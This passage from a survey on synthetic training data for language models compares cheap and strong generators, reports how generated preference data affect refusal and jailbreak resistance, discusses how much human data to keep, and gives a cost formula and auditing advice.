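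Price differences between commercial models can be much larger. In August 2024 Google charged $10.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro and $0.30 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so Bansal and colleagues compared one Pro solution with 35 from Flash. Flash's data covered 81% of the problems and Pro's 61.1%, and training on Flash's data instead of Pro's gave the three students relative gains of 31.6%, 14.4% and 10.9%. Five Flash solutions cost about a seventh as much as one from Pro and still gave gains of 19.1%, 9.8% and 5.7%. These models are now old, but the comparison depends only on their relative prices and abilities.

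The result is less reliable without known answers. More than 65% of the unfiltered solutions from both Gemma models were wrong, and filtering with a language-model judge reduced this to about 25%. Students trained on the strong model's data did slightly better, whether or not the judge had filtered it. Flash kept its advantage over Pro in the same test. However, five unfiltered Flash solutions worked better than 35 for two of the three students, probably because the larger set contained more wrong answers. Results on coding were also mixed.

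The known answers also make this study different from OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments. A reliable check removed most of the generator's mistakes before training, so the study gives little evidence about work that nobody can judge.

### Cheap generators for preference and safety data

Preference data only require one response to be better than the other, and neither has to be correct. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a strong model can therefore learn from two weak responses. They demonstrate this with a trivial quality, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings before training. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. When it was instead trained with direct preference optimisation to prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81.1. The model had learned the direction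 of the difference, that more headings are better, and wrote far more than either example contained.

Geng and colleagues then simplified the recipe for Tülu 3, an open chatbot. The original recipe used strong models' responses to 271,000 prompts, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or 3.7 cents per prompt. Geng and colleagues skipped the scoring and took every preferred response from a small model and every rejected one from an even smaller model of the same family. When the preferred responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model, generation needed about 6% of the original compute.

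The table shows the results of training the same 8-billion-parameter model on different pairs. Higher scores are better.

| Preference data | General ability, 11 tests | Refusal of unsafe requests | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3B preferred to Llama 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
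| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |

The cheapest way to match Tülu 3's general ability also caused the largest loss of resistance to jailbreaks. Qwen 3B is generally more capable than Qwen 1.5B but easier to jailbreak, scoring 57.6 for resistance against 71.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that training a model to prefer Qwen 3B's responses therefore weakened its resistance. Resistance also fell with the original data, which they attribute to the prompts that all the datasets shared. A developer who uses model size as a proxy for quality should therefore check that the larger model is better at what the data are meant to teach.

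Using a stronger generator does not reliably help. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on preference pairs from several sources, using the same 10,000 safety prompts. The choice of source made little difference on general tasks. The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful requests, averaged over the six models from the published figures. GPT-4o judged the first measure, and the second is a cruder keyword test for stock refusal phrases.

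| Preferred response | Rejected response | Success rate, GPT-4o judge | Success rate, keyword test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 14% | 54% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Original human-labelled pair | Original human-labelled pair | 26% | 74% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from six similar-sized models | 28% | 63% |
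| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 55% | 85% |
| Human-chosen response from the dataset | The model's own | 57% | 86% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last three rows to differences in style. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the student's own almost perfectly, so the student could satisfy the training objective by learning GPT-4o's style. Matching the responses for length and relevance to the prompt, and cleaning up their format, did not solve the problem.

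The three synthetic sets that did well also had a reward model choose the best and worst responses, whereas the pairs in the last three rows went unchecked. It is therefore fairer to compare only the sets that used the reward model, and among these the advantage of a model's own responses shrinks to 8–14 percentage points. On the keyword test, responses from the pool of 11 models did better than the model's own. The results are good evidence against pairing GPT-4o's answers with a weak student's without checking them, but weaker evidence that a model always learns safety best from its own responses.

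Other studies find that a generator's strength is a poor guide to its value. In *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024), the small open model Gemma-2-9b-it was a better source of responses than GPT-4. Measures of quality, difficulty and length did not explain this because they did not account for the generator's compatibility with the student. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tests generators more directly by training Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples from each candidate and comparing the resulting scores. Such a trial is cheap and measures each generator's effect on the trained model.

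### How much human data to keep

Ashok and May (2024) provide the most direct evidence on the share of human data in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*. They took eight datasets for question answering and fact verification (checking whether a text supports a claim) and replaced the human-written training examples with generated ones step by step. Class imbalance was one source of error, since about 90% of the generated claims were true until the researchers corrected the balance.

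Performance fell only slightly as generated examples replaced human ones, up to 90% of the data, but replacing the last 10% caused a severe decline. Adding as few as 125 human examples reliably improved models that had trained only on generated data. Adding 200 human examples could help as much as adding roughly ten times as many generated ones, and the cyberbullying study found a similar ratio.

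The 90% figure is not a rule for every dataset. A set of 125 human examples is 10% of 1,250 examples but only 0.1% of 125,000, so the number of human examples may matter more than their share. Ashok and May also found no sharp fall in performance when they tested the models on data from a different domain. The last human examples may therefore help partly by showing the conventions of a particular dataset, which is less useful if real cases don't follow those conventions.

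Later studies also find that a small share of human data helps a lot, but they differ on the best share. In *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025), adding generated examples to human-coded ones improved a classifier of open-ended answers. The gains peaked when about 80% of the examples were generated, which meant only around 200 generated examples and 50 human-coded ones. In the cyberbullying study, by contrast, generated messages gave no improvement once half of the authentic ones were available.

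The evidence is less clear for safety preferences. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, pairs with no human-written responses, selected by a reward model, produced safer models than the original human-labelled pairs. Human judgement may still have entered through the reward model's training. The experiment also did not vary the human share step by step, so it does not test for a fall near 90%.

### The cost of an accepted example

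A filter rejects some of what a developer pays to generate, and people may check a sample of the rest. A simple formula for the average cost of each accepted example is:

cost = (g + c) / a + s · h

Here g is the cost of generating one draft, c is the cost of checking it automatically, a is the share of drafts that pass, s is the share of accepted examples that people audit, and h is the price of one human check. The first part is divided by a because the developer pays for every draft, including those that fail, while people check only accepted examples.

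As an illustration, suppose a draft has 1,000 tokens and the generator costs $10 per million tokens, close to the 2024 price of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each draft then costs 1 cent to generate. Suppose also that the automatic check costs half a cent, and that a person paid $20 an hour spends three minutes on each audited example, which costs $1.

| Acceptance rate | Audited share | Generation and automatic checks | Human audit | Cost per accepted example | Cost of 10,000 examples |
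|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | $0.03 | $0.05 | $0.08 | $800 |
| 10% | 5% | $0.15 | $0.05 | $0.20 | $2,000 |
| 50% | 25% | $0.03 | $0.25 | $0.28 | $2,800 |
| 10% | 25% | $0.15 | $0.25 | $0.40 | $4,000 |
| 50% | 100% | $0.03 | $1.00 | $1.03 | $10,300 |

In the first row, people account for more than 60% of the cost although they see only one example in 20. A much cheaper generator would save little. At Gemini 1.5 Flash's 2024 price of $0.30 per million tokens, a draft would cost 0.03 cents and the total would fall from 8 cents to about 6. That saving would disappear if the acceptance rate dropped below about 18%, because the developer would have to check many more drafts. Bansal and colleagues left the cost of checking out of their comparison because comparing a final answer with a known one is almost free.

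Geng and colleagues' recipe is an extreme case in which c and s are zero and a is essentially 1. It is very cheap, but the trained model lost resistance to jailbreaks, a problem that can go unnoticed without a check.

The formula can also compare generated examples with human ones. If one human-written example is worth ten generated ones at 8 cents each, the human-written one is better value at any price below 80 cents. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) cites earlier work in which labels from GPT-3.5 cost about a twentieth as much as those from hired annotators. At that ratio, ten model labels would cost half as much as one human label. Specialist judgement costs more than ordinary annotation, but models may also be worse at replacing it.

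These figures exclude the cost of writing the policy, training the model and running a classifier afterwards. They also count wrongly labelled examples as accepted. If 10% of the accepted examples have wrong labels, the first row's cost per correct example is about 8.9 cents.

### Spending the human share well

An audit that estimates only the overall error rate does not need a larger sample for a larger dataset. In a random sample of 500 examples, an observed error rate of 10% has a margin of about 2.6 percentage points either way, whether the full dataset has 10,000 examples or 100,000. At $1 per check, auditing 500 of 100,000 examples would add half a cent to the cost of each example. But estimating the error rate separately for each of 51 subcategories, with 100 checks each, would take 5,100 checks and cost $5,100.

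Auditors should label examples before they see the model's answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested models on 20 labels for 200 quotations, a task that left much room for interpretation. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against labels from people working alone. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so the models agreed with each other more than with people. Performance also looked significantly better when the reference labels came from people who had reviewed a model's suggestions. Auditors who see the model's answers first could therefore approve a dataset that independent reviewers would reject.

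*JABER* (2026) covers the related case where human and model annotators share a bias, so another opinion of the same kind adds little. The method starts from an existing label and chooses the quality check that should reduce expected loss the most. The paper also describes QUORUM, an earlier method that divides a fixed budget between human and model annotators and can buy several judgements of the same item.

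Human labels are more valuable on some examples than on others. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues built a router that sends each preference pair to either a person or a language model, aiming for better annotations than a less selective split would give. A cheap annotator can be good enough for many pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) builds on a finding that a weak model trained on some human labels sometimes supervised a stronger model as well as humans did, or better.

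A developer must also decide whether to ask people to write the correct label or to choose the better of two model outputs. Writing the label usually takes more effort but gives more information. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) treat a preference as partial information about the label and calculate how to divide a fixed budget between the two. They prove that their estimator is as precise as possible when the sample is very large. The method is designed to estimate properties of a population, such as an average, so it applies more directly to an audit than to selecting training examples.
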